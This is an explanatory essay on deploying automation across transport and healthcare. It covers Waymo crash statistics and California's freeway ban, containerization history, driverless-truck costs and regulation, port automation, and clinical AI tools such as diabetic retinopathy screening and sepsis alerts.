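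Lyu and colleagues suggest that studies disagree because researchers who assume that cars communicate and follow one another closely tend to find gains, while tests of commercial systems have found cautious following distances and slow reactions. Their own recordings of automated driving at high speeds come mostly from highways, so they may reflect the road as much as the software.

These results are compatible with Song's because the two kinds of model leave out different effects. In slow traffic, long gaps waste road space and also give other drivers room to cut in, so the loss might be larger in a model that includes both effects. At freeway speeds, shorter gaps would offset some of the loss from cut-ins. For a city that expects robotaxis to relieve its rush hour, the slow-traffic result matters more than the average.

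### Mostly hit from behind, but less often than people are

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers Waymo's reports of 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that, per mile, Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers in the same areas and had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. This seems to contradict the idea that Waymos brake strangely and surprise the people behind them.

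Both findings can be true because the share of one type of crash also depends on the number of other crashes. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance. In 25 of them the driver is hit from behind, and in 20 the driver runs into the vehicle ahead. That split is invented, and the Waymo column comes from applying the study's percentages to it, including a 91% lower rate of running into the vehicle ahead.

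| Crashes over the same distance | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 25 | 15 |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 20 | 2 |
| All others | 55 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 32 |

Hits from behind fall by ten, but their share of crashes rises from 25% to 47%. That share grows by a factor of 0.60/0.32, or about 1.9, whatever the original split. Waymo has removed most of the crashes that a driver can prevent alone, so a larger share of the remaining crashes depends on somebody else. The 78 crashes are more serious and more recent than those in the study, so the numbers should not match exactly.

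Of the 48 hits from behind, 24 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any car would have stopped. Thirteen happened while it was moving, and six while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Excessive politeness can explain only a few of the 48. Understanding AI found cases that may have involved braking for no good reason, including one where the car reacted to an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

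IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains why crash reports from driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare. Companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers reviewed 736 reports from several companies and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. The sorting involved judgement, but the remaining bias probably favours the human drivers, since real people also fail to report crashes they should.

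The advantage varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though over a small number of miles. Understanding AI cites Waymo's own figures through 2025 of 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. These figures are strong evidence about ordinary driving but weaker evidence about rare situations in which a car stops somewhere dangerous and another person has to deal with it.

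### When stopping makes things worse

Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 m past the on-ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it in the next two minutes. A fifth hit a pickup truck while trying to do the same, and the truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

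When a driverless car stops, other people may also have to move it. In Miami, according to one passenger, a Waymo reached the edge of its permitted area on a highway on-ramp and blocked the ramp for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Emergency workers had to lift the car off him.

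A rule that the car should move after a collision would be no safer. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise has since lost its California permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. Whether the car should move depends on whether anyone is under it, which a bystander can see more easily than the car's sensors can detect.

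Companies handle some of these situations with remote staff who respond to requests from the cars. During the San Francisco power cut, requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Hiring staff in proportion to the fleet would not have helped, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 30. If a power cut raises this to 90, then after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request waits five minutes. With twice as many cars and staff, 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next one still waits five minutes.

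Ordinary requests for help come at random, so a larger fleet smooths them out and each staff member can look after more cars. In a power cut, the cars all send requests at the same time, and a larger fleet no longer has this advantage. The company has to either pay for staff who are idle on most days or build cars that need help less often, and Waymo mainly did the second. Cars in a fleet can also fail together without any outside cause. According to Understanding AI, cars from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan in April 2026, some of them on freeways, and several crashes apparently followed.

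### California's freeway ban

A confused driverless car can usually stop on a city street without much danger, but stopping on a freeway is itself a hazard. Freeway traffic also depends on temporary instructions, such as a row of cones or a police car moving slowly across the lanes. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that people once expected freeways, which have no pedestrians or traffic lights, to be the easiest roads to automate.

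Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in Los Angeles in November 2025 and had to suspend them twice within about a year. The first pause, in May 2026, followed several cases of cars driving into sections closed for construction, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In June, Waymo reported more than a dozen such cases to federal regulators. It updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

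Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

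On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering places where people were working, even after the earlier corrections. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the department will lift the ban. Waymo replied that the US 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

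The department's order covers only California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo still tests on freeways with a specialist at the wheel and gives more than half a million rides a week on other streets. Planetizen reported on 30 November that the cars were still off the highways, and the department had given no date for their return.

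The ban slows Waymo's cars on long trips. A 15-mile journey takes 15 minutes at 60 miles an hour and 36 minutes at 25, so each car can carry fewer passengers across a city. Here the human partner that limits output is a regulator, and Waymo cannot get around the limit by hiring more staff.

Waymo's low crash rate does not show that the department was wrong. Three entries into closures without an injury are weak evidence about the danger to a road crew. If each entry had a one-in-five chance of hurting somebody, all three would still end harmlessly about half the time. The cars also share software, so if one makes a mistake at a row of cones, the next may repeat it a minute later, whereas human drivers seldom make the same mistake one after another. However, nobody has published how many freeway miles the cars had driven when these incidents occurred, or how often human drivers enter closures,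 so it is unclear whether Waymo is worse than people at avoiding them.

The officer on Interstate 280 had to use a patrol car as a barrier because the usual signal had not worked and there was no driver to wave at. The workers at Burlingame relied on traffic obeying the closure, and if a driverless car missed it, they would have had no driver to shout to.

New state rules also let emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary, and its cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The Sierra Daily News adds that companies that ignore such an order risk losing their permits, and that the rules set new standards for remote staff. The boundaries should help at a fire or a large crash, where the danger stays in one place. They would have done little on Interstate 280, because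 a car at 65 miles an hour covers more than two miles in two minutes, and a traffic break moves along the road with the officers. Extending the system to roadworks would give crews the extra task of updating the boundary whenever they moved the cones.

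## Freight deployments and the handoffs between trucks, docks and ports

Robotaxi companies have to cope with whoever is on the street, but freight companies can choose their roads and often have some say over the yards at each end, so they can redesign the handoffs as well as the vehicle. Shipping lines redesigned their handoffs between the 1950s and the 1970s by moving most general cargo into steel containers. Containerization is the best-documented case of a transport chain that paid off only after most of its links had changed.

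### What the shipping container needed

In 1954 the cargo ship Warrior carried about 5,000 tons of mixed goods, made up of 194,582 separate items, from Brooklyn to Bremerhaven, in Germany. *The Box* (Levinson, 2006), a history of the shipping container, describes a US government study of the voyage. Loading took six days, including one lost to a strike. The crossing took ten and a half days and unloading took four, so the ship spent about half the time in port. Cargo handling in the two ports made up 36.8% of the cost of moving the goods and the crossing only 11.5%, so even a free crossing would have cut the total cost by little more than a tenth.

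Malcom McLean, who owned a trucking company, sent 58 trailer bodies from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker in April 1956. By the company's own estimate, loading them cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo. Yet regular container services did not cross the Atlantic until 1966, because containers save little until all the ships, ports and vehicles that move them are equipped to handle them.

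Container sizes were one obstacle. McLean's company used 35-foot containers and Matson, which served Hawaii, used 24-foot ones. Each company had chosen a length to suit its own trucks and routes, and neither company's containers fit the other's ships. During the 1960s, standards committees settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet and on a common corner fitting, so that any crane could lift any company's container.

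Container cranes were expensive and needed a steady supply of boxes. Matson's first dockside container crane, which opened at Alameda, California, in 1959, could move a 20-ton box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour. That was more than 40 times what a gang could move with a ship's own winches. But the crane would have sat idle without container ships to unload, and a shipping line that bought those ships needed ports with cranes to unload them quickly. Trucks and railway wagons also had to carry the boxes inland, or dockworkers would have emptied them on the quay and most of the saving would have been lost. Ports, shipping lines, truckers and railways therefore had to adopt containers together, which no single firm could arrange.

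The dockworkers also had to agree. On the US West Coast, union rules capped the weight a gang could lift at once and required larger crews than the work needed. In October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union gave up most of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years to guarantee regular members a minimum weekly income if work ran short, and to pay $7,920 to each man who retired at 65 after 25 years on the docks. They also agreed not to lay off regular members. Trade grew so fast that the income guarantee went unused. Much of the early saving came from heavier loads and smaller gangs on ordinary cargo, so the employers gained before many containers arrived.

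### What containers did for trade

*Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2016) uses differences in when countries opened their first container facilities, between 1966 and 1983. Its main measure counts two trading partners as containerised only once both have such facilities. Pairs with one adopter stay in the comparison group, which makes sense if a container needs equipment at both ends. In a 2013 version of the paper, trade between industrial countries was about 320% higher five years after both had adopted and 790% higher after twenty. The gains were smaller when one or both partners were developing countries. By comparison, a free-trade agreement raised trade by about 45% over twenty years.

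A ninefold increase in trade is probably too much to credit to the container. Most rich countries adopted it within a few years of one another, while their trade was growing for other reasons. Trade in goods that do not fit in containers, such as cars, also rose. Bernhofen and colleagues interpret this as a spillover, since a car factory benefits when its parts arrive in containers, but something else could have been raising trade among the early adopters.

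*Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization* (Hummels, 2007) found that the measured price of ocean shipping fell little in the decades after containers arrived, partly because fuel became more expensive. Shippers may have gained more from faster and more reliable delivery, which freight rates do not measure. The gain in cargo handling is clearer. Bernhofen and colleagues cite a rise in dock labour productivity from 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 to 30 in 1970.

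McLean began with trucks, ships and terminals that one company controlled, so fewer partners had to agree. Driverless trucks have been deployed in a similar way.

### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Kodiak removed people from the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, before attempting it on long highway routes. Its trucks there carry sand to oil wells within a limited area, for customers who can adapt their sites. At the end of June 2026, 35 trucks were running with nobody on board, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Paxton describes this work as a retreat from interstate trucking, at a time when the developers Starsky Robotics and Locomation closed and Waymo and Uber gave up their truck projects.

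Kodiak plans to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026. It tracks progress on its safety case, the evidence that its trucks can operate safely, as a percentage complete. That figure rose from 84% in February to 93% at the end of August. At the same pace, it would reach 100% in January 2027, so Kodiak has to work slightly faster to meet its deadline. Kodiak calculates the percentage itself, and the last few items may be harder than the earlier ones.

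Aurora has more highway experience. It passed 100,000 driverless miles in early October 2025, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The total was 370,000 in April and 440,000 by June. These figures suggest a steady 35,000 to 50,000 miles a month. TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reports that Aurora expected to have ten driverless trucks by the end of 2025. The trucks it runs for the carrier Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week, so two or three trucks at that rate would cover the monthly total.

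Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists 12 routes, including new ones between Dallas and Oklahoma City that still had a person supervising. Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (July 2026) lists ten driverless routes across the southern United States. Aurora has not attributed any collision to its own system. Its first-quarter revenue was $1 million, and delivering the service cost $6 million.

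Aurora launched its second-generation truck in July 2026 on the Dallas–Houston route. The truck combines International's LT tractor with a hardware kit designed to last a million miles and cost no more than half as much as the previous one. Aurora (2026) expected its contractor Roush to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October, and to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of December. If all 200 matched Werner's mileage, they would drive about 42 million miles a year, or 0.07% of the 60 billion miles that Aurora projects as its potential market in 2028.

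### The observer who came back

Aurora began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer in that seat because its truck maker, Paccar, had requested one, citing prototype parts in the base vehicle. Aurora said the truck did not need an observer to operate safely. Most of the 440,000 driverless miles therefore had a person in the cab.

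The request held up growth for over a year. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported in autumn 2025 that the coming International trucks would run without the observer. Aurora planned to launch them in the second quarter of 2026, but they arrived in July, with no one in the cab.

Aurora's new fleet runs without an observer because Aurora changed truck makers. The launch did not change Paccar's request for an observer in the older trucks. The two companies are still working together on a later model that Paccar would equip on its own assembly line. Paccar's permission limited output only until Aurora had another supplier, which took more than a year to qualify.

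### The driver's other work

Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, argue that forecasts of mass unemployment among truckers overlook how much of the job is not driving. They estimate that automation of highway driving would threaten 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs, far fewer than the total number of truck drivers. Somebody still has to do the remaining work, and on a driverless run it passes to several people:

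| Driver's duty | Who does it on a driverless run |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck before a trip | A certified inspector |
| Coupling and swapping trailers | Terminal staff |
| Fuelling | Terminal staff; Aurora was testing truck stops with a person on board in May 2026 |
| Stopping at weigh stations | The truck, in supervised tests |
| Signing for the load and noting damage | Staff at the warehouse or terminal, or a local driver |
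| Warning traffic after a breakdown | Flashing beacons on the cab, under an exemption granted in October 2026 |
| Changing a tyre or arranging a tow | A repair crew that the company sends out |
| Waiting at a loading dock | A local driver, or nobody if the truck can leave its trailer |

Setting out roadside warnings is a minor duty, but it can hold up a whole driverless trucking service. Federal rules give the driver of a stopped truck ten minutes to set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. Paxton notes that a stopped truck can block several lanes or hide the road ahead, and describes the rule as a major problem for Aurora's rollout. BriefTea's *US Clears Cab Beacons for Self-Driving Trucks* says that Aurora and Kodiak had both called the rule a barrier to commercial service, because nobody is on board to place the triangles.

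In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates American trucking companies, allowed driverless trucks to use beacons instead of warning triangles for five years. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association questioned whether the beacons are as safe.

Whether beacons on the cab warn drivers as well as triangles do probably depends on the road. Beacons start at once, while a trucker may spend several dangerous minutes walking back along the shoulder to place triangles. On a straight highway at night, approaching drivers can see a flashing light from far away. But where a hill or a bend hides the truck, a beacon on the cab gives no warning until the truck is in view. In those places, the rules tell the trucker to put a triangle up to 500 feet back,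 a distance a car at 65 miles an hour covers in about five seconds.

Waiting costs more than any of these duties. The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, found in *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024) that customers had delayed drivers at 39% of stops in 2023. Waiting also uses up a human driver's legal working hours. A driverless truck has no such limit and no driver to pay, so delay costs less, but the tractor still earns nothing while it queues. The truck can avoid the wait by leaving its trailer and collecting a loaded one, but customers first have to provide spare trailers and space to park them.

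### When two handoffs cost more than the driver

In a transfer hub system, a local driver takes a trailer from the customer to a terminal beside the highway. A driverless truck hauls it to another terminal, and a second local driver delivers it. The system replaces one driver's long trip with two short trips and two trailer swaps, so it saves money only if the highway savings exceed the cost of the handoffs.

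The American Transportation Research Institute's *An Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2025) puts the average cost of running a truck in 2024 at $2.26 a mile, including about $1.00 for driver pay and benefits. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says Aurora aims to charge at least $0.85 a mile for its driving system when customers own the trucks, and over $2 a mile when Aurora also provides the truck and insurance.

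With the $0.85 subscription, a driverless mile costs $2.26 − $1.00 + $0.85, or $2.11, which saves 15 cents. Consider a 600-mile highway journey with 20 local miles at each end, where each local driver returns empty. Suppose a trailer swap costs $75, with $45 covering half an hour of a local truck and driver and $30 covering terminal staff and inspection. The local distances and the swap price are invented.

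| | One driver, door to door | Driverless highway leg with two hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, 600 miles | $1,356 | $1,266 |
| Local miles with the load, 40 | $90 | $90 |
| Empty local miles, 40 | $0 | $90 |
| Two trailer swaps | $0 | $150 |
| Total | $1,446 | $1,596 |

The driverless truck saves $90 on the highway, and the handoffs add $240. To break even, the highway leg would have to be 240/0.15, or 1,600 miles. The distance falls if the saving per mile is larger, or if the truck can drive all the way to one customer and avoid a hub:

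| Arrangement | Saving per highway mile | Break-even with two hubs | Break-even with one hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription at $0.85 | $0.15 | 1,600 miles | 800 miles |
| Full service at $2.00 | $0.26 | 920 miles | 460 miles |
| Subscription, with truck and trailer payments halved | $0.35 | 690 miles | 340 miles |
| Free driving system | $1.00 | 240 miles | 120 miles |

The third row reflects Aurora's argument that its trucks can more than double their weekly mileage, which spreads the purchase price over more miles. The row halves truck and trailer payments, which averaged $0.39 a mile in 2024. This is a generous estimate, because a truck that covers twice the distance wears out sooner, and trailers still wait at docks.

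Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles. With hubs at both ends and these costs, the handoffs would cancel the whole saving on that route even if the driving system were free. A 600-mile route such as Fort Worth to El Paso would break even only with fewer handoffs or with a bigger saving than Aurora's price targets allow. If each local driver brought another load back to the hub, the extra cost would fall to $150, and the break-even distance with the subscription would fall to 1,000 miles.

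The sum also leaves out speed. American truck drivers may drive for 11 hours before they must rest for ten. At 55 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes a single driver about 28 hours with the rest, and a driverless truck about 18. Some customers would pay for the faster trip, and some carriers can't find enough people willing to drive the long routes. The chief executive of Hirschbach, the carrier that plans to buy 500 Aurora trucks, said the system would take the longer and less desirable trips and give drivers more flexibility.

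Aurora is removing the hubs because each one requires a local driver and a swap. Dropping one hub halves the break-even distance, the same effect as doubling the saving on every highway mile. Aurora expects most of its 2026 revenue to come from runs between customers' own facilities, and it is preparing to drive inside the yards of three customers, Hirschbach, Werner and Detmar. In Houston, its trucks already drive seven miles between the highway and their destination.

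### Automated ports

Ports have used automation for longer than trucking has, and terminals such as those in Rotterdam have run driverless vehicles since the 1990s. A port operator can keep the public out and lay out the site for machines. Many terminals now use cranes that stack containers without an operator in the cab, and driverless vehicles that carry containers from the ship. Paxton gives Westwell, a Shanghai company that builds driverless trucks for ports, as an example of starting in a confined place.

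The labour savings are clearer than any gain in output. In *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018), the consultancy McKinsey reported that people in the industry expected automation to cut operating costs by 25% to 55% and raise productivity by 10% to 35%. Operating costs had fallen by 15% to 35%, but productivity had also fallen, by 7% to 15%. *Container Port Automation* (2021), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, similarly found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

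These comparisons are imperfect because operators tend to automate where wages are high or land is scarce, so the automated and conventional ports differ in other ways. Some new terminals also do much better than the average. The operator of the automated terminal at Qingdao, in China, has reported more than 50 container lifts per crane-hour, compared with 25 to 35 at many ports. It built the terminal around the machines, while other ports have had to fit automation into an existing yard.

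Handoffs are part of the reason port automation has disappointed. A ship's crane, often with a human operator, can lift the next box only if a vehicle is waiting beneath it. A port's machines also have to handle ships that arrive late and trucks that arrive in bunches. When a box is damaged or its paperwork is wrong, a skilled docker can improvise, but an automated yard may have to stop a crane or lane so a person can enter safely.

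Studies of how automation affects jobs at ports differ according to who funded them. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022), a study for the West Coast employers, found that paid dockworker hours at the two automated terminals of Los Angeles and Long Beach rose by 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% at the other terminals. *Someone Else's Ocean* (Economic Roundtable, 2022), a study for the dockworkers' union, estimated that automation removed 572 full-time jobs in each of 2020 and 2021. Both can be right, because an automated terminal may need fewer hours for each container and still employ more people if it draws ships from other terminals, which then employ fewer.

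### The dockworkers' contract on the East Coast

On the US East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) has kept the most advanced machines out of ports. In June 2024 it broke off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to process trucks without union labour. The gate is a handoff between trucking and the port, and the union saw processing trucks there as its members' work. The union went on strike for three days that October.

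Members approved the resulting six-year contract in February 2025. It raises wages by about 62% and runs until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which run without any human involvement. Employers can bring in semi-automated equipment, such as stacking cranes that a person supervises, but must provide union jobs alongside it.

In terms of Amdahl's formula, the contract keeps the machines' share of the work below 100% until 2030, whatever the technology can do. But if automated terminals are usually no more productive than conventional ones, the ban may reduce output only a little for now and mainly protect jobs. It could reduce output more if terminals like Qingdao's became normal elsewhere. The workers' higher pay also gives employers more reason to seek an end to the ban when the contract expires.

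In the 1960 West Coast agreement, the union accepted the machines in return for a share of the gains, while the ILA took higher pay and kept control over the machines. The earlier agreement depended on growing trade, which kept most members in work, and on a single union and employers' association that could negotiate for the whole coast.

### The Teamsters' suit in California

Long-haul trucking has no such pair of negotiators, since most of its drivers have no union. The Teamsters, whose members include many parcel and local drivers, have therefore taken the dispute to legislators, regulators and courts. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a person aboard heavy autonomous trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

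On 28 April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted its ban on testing autonomous vehicles that weigh more than 10,000 pounds. On 5 August Teamsters California filed a petition asking a judge in Alameda Superior Court to repeal the new rules. According to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*, the union objects to the department's procedure, arguing that it avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and did not properly weigh the risks to other road users. If the court agreed, the department could presumably complete the missing studies and issue similar rules again, so a win for the union might only delay the trucks.

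The first permits under those rules require a safety driver behind the wheel. They also bar testing on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, unless the truck is taking a direct route between destinations. Carriers cannot save a driver's wage in California until the state allows the next stage.

A repeal would matter most for routes that cross the state line. A driverless truck from Texas would have to stop at a transfer hub in Arizona and hand its trailer to a human driver, solely because of the law. At the costs above, one extra swap would cancel the subscription's savings on 500 miles of highway. Aurora says California's rule change supports a coast-to-coast network.

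The Department of Transportation's new strategy includes plans for driverless-truck regulations and freight corridors that cross state lines, according to Lockridge (2026) in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants a single American standard so that companies can use the vehicles they develop in every state. This could remove the handoff at the state line even if the Teamsters won in Alameda, but the department still has to write the rules.

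## AI in working hospitals

Unlike freight companies, which can choose their routes and rebuild their yards, hospitals have to accept the patients who arrive, and another department or organisation often handles the next step in their care. Software that reads an image or predicts an illness helps a patient only if somebody acts on the result in time.

### Eye screening and the trip to a specialist

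Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the retina, often before the patient notices anything wrong. In Thailand, nurses at local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google supplied software that graded a photograph within minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines its use at 11 clinics.

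In the first six months the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses expected this to cause needless hardship and discouraged patients from taking part.

People who take retinal photographs for AI screening can improve with practice. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study of public clinics, agreement between the software and the reference grading rose from 0 in February to 0.71 in June, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance. The researchers credit much of this to the optometrist's better pictures. But of the 64 people referred to a specialist, only nine followed the advice, and five of those went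 to facilities with no eye care.

That 14% is a minimum, because the team reached only 28 of the 64 people. Nine of those 28 had gone, and 11 of the 19 who had not gone blamed the harvest season.

Faster results somewhat improve attendance at referral appointments. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which attendance was 51.5% among patients given the software's result immediately and 39.6% among those referred after human grading. In the telemedicine study *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening at the point of care*, 29% of referred patients saw a retina specialist.

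If screening software catches 90% of people with a disease and 51.5% of those referred attend their appointments, about 46% of the people who need a specialist see one. Perfect software would raise that to 51.5%, while increasing attendance to 75% would raise it to 67.5%. Yet many economic studies of AI screening leave attendance out or assume it is the same with and without AI, according to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

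### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with 4% higher mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so hospitals have reason to want an early warning.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a sepsis warning system called TREWS and deployed it at five hospitals. When the system raised an alert, a clinician had to examine the patient and record whether sepsis was likely. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) compared sepsis patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts were confirmed later or never. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

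Patients with quick confirmations also got their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner. At 4% an hour, that would account for a reduction of only about 7%. Quick confirmation may also bring other help, such as fluids and closer attention. Or clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, and those patients would have done better anyway. The study can't separate these explanations, but it does show that clinicians used the system, since they evaluated 89% of the alerts.

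A much more widely used system performed worse. Epic, an electronic health records company, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's accuracy score in outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so part of its signal came from doctors who already suspected an infection.

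*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first at every site. For comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score in time. During a patient's first hour, the model could not reliably produce a score without a blood count, so the test excluded cases that began in that hour without one. The second row below counts those cases as missed.

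| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases too early for the model to score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases flagged (calculated) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, when the model was right | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The sepsis model depends on the laboratory for data and on nurses and doctors to check its alerts. At Michigan, its alert threshold would flag about 51 patients a day, about seven of whom had sepsis. If ruling sepsis in or out took ten minutes per patient, the checks would take more than eight hours of staff time a day. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, but Wong and colleagues note that this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. They did not measure whether the model saved lives. As of August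 2025, more than 100 organisations still used its first version.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that software would read images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals in America and Britain want more radiologists than they can hire. In *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, Mousa (2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015 and roughly a tenth more after inflation. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, according to a *New York Times* report from May 2025. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' census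 for 2024 found 29% fewer consultant radiologists than the health service needed, and demand for CT and MRI scans was growing faster than the workforce.

Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. By Amdahl's formula, software that did all the reading instantly would let the same staff handle 1.56 times as much work. If demand for imaging grew by 4.5% a year, it would absorb that gain in about ten years.

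Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast about accuracy has held up better than his forecast about jobs. But the failure of the jobs forecast is weak evidence about the next ten years, because most of the products hospitals could buy in the past ten looked for only one or a few conditions each. A program that reads every kind of scan and drafts the whole report would remove a much larger share of radiologists' work.

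### How a few more referrals lengthen a queue

Software that finds more disease sends more patients to the next step. Suppose a hospital has one scanner that handles ten patients a day on average. Patients arrive at random, scan lengths vary at random, and nobody gives up waiting. By queueing theory, the average time from referral to the end of the scan is then 1/(10 − referrals per day) days.

| Referrals per day | Average time from referral to end of scan |
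|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.8 | 5 days |
| 10 | Grows without limit |

In a simple queueing model of a scanner that can handle an average of 10 patients a day, if AI raises referrals from 9 to 9.5 a day, less than 6%, the average time from referral to completed scan doubles. The scanner can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, and the closer it runs to capacity, the less chance it has to catch up. If every scan took the same time, the average would be about half as long, but the same increase in referrals would still nearly double it. Real hospitals add evening sessions or send patients elsewhere when a list gets long, so their queues seldom grow without limit.

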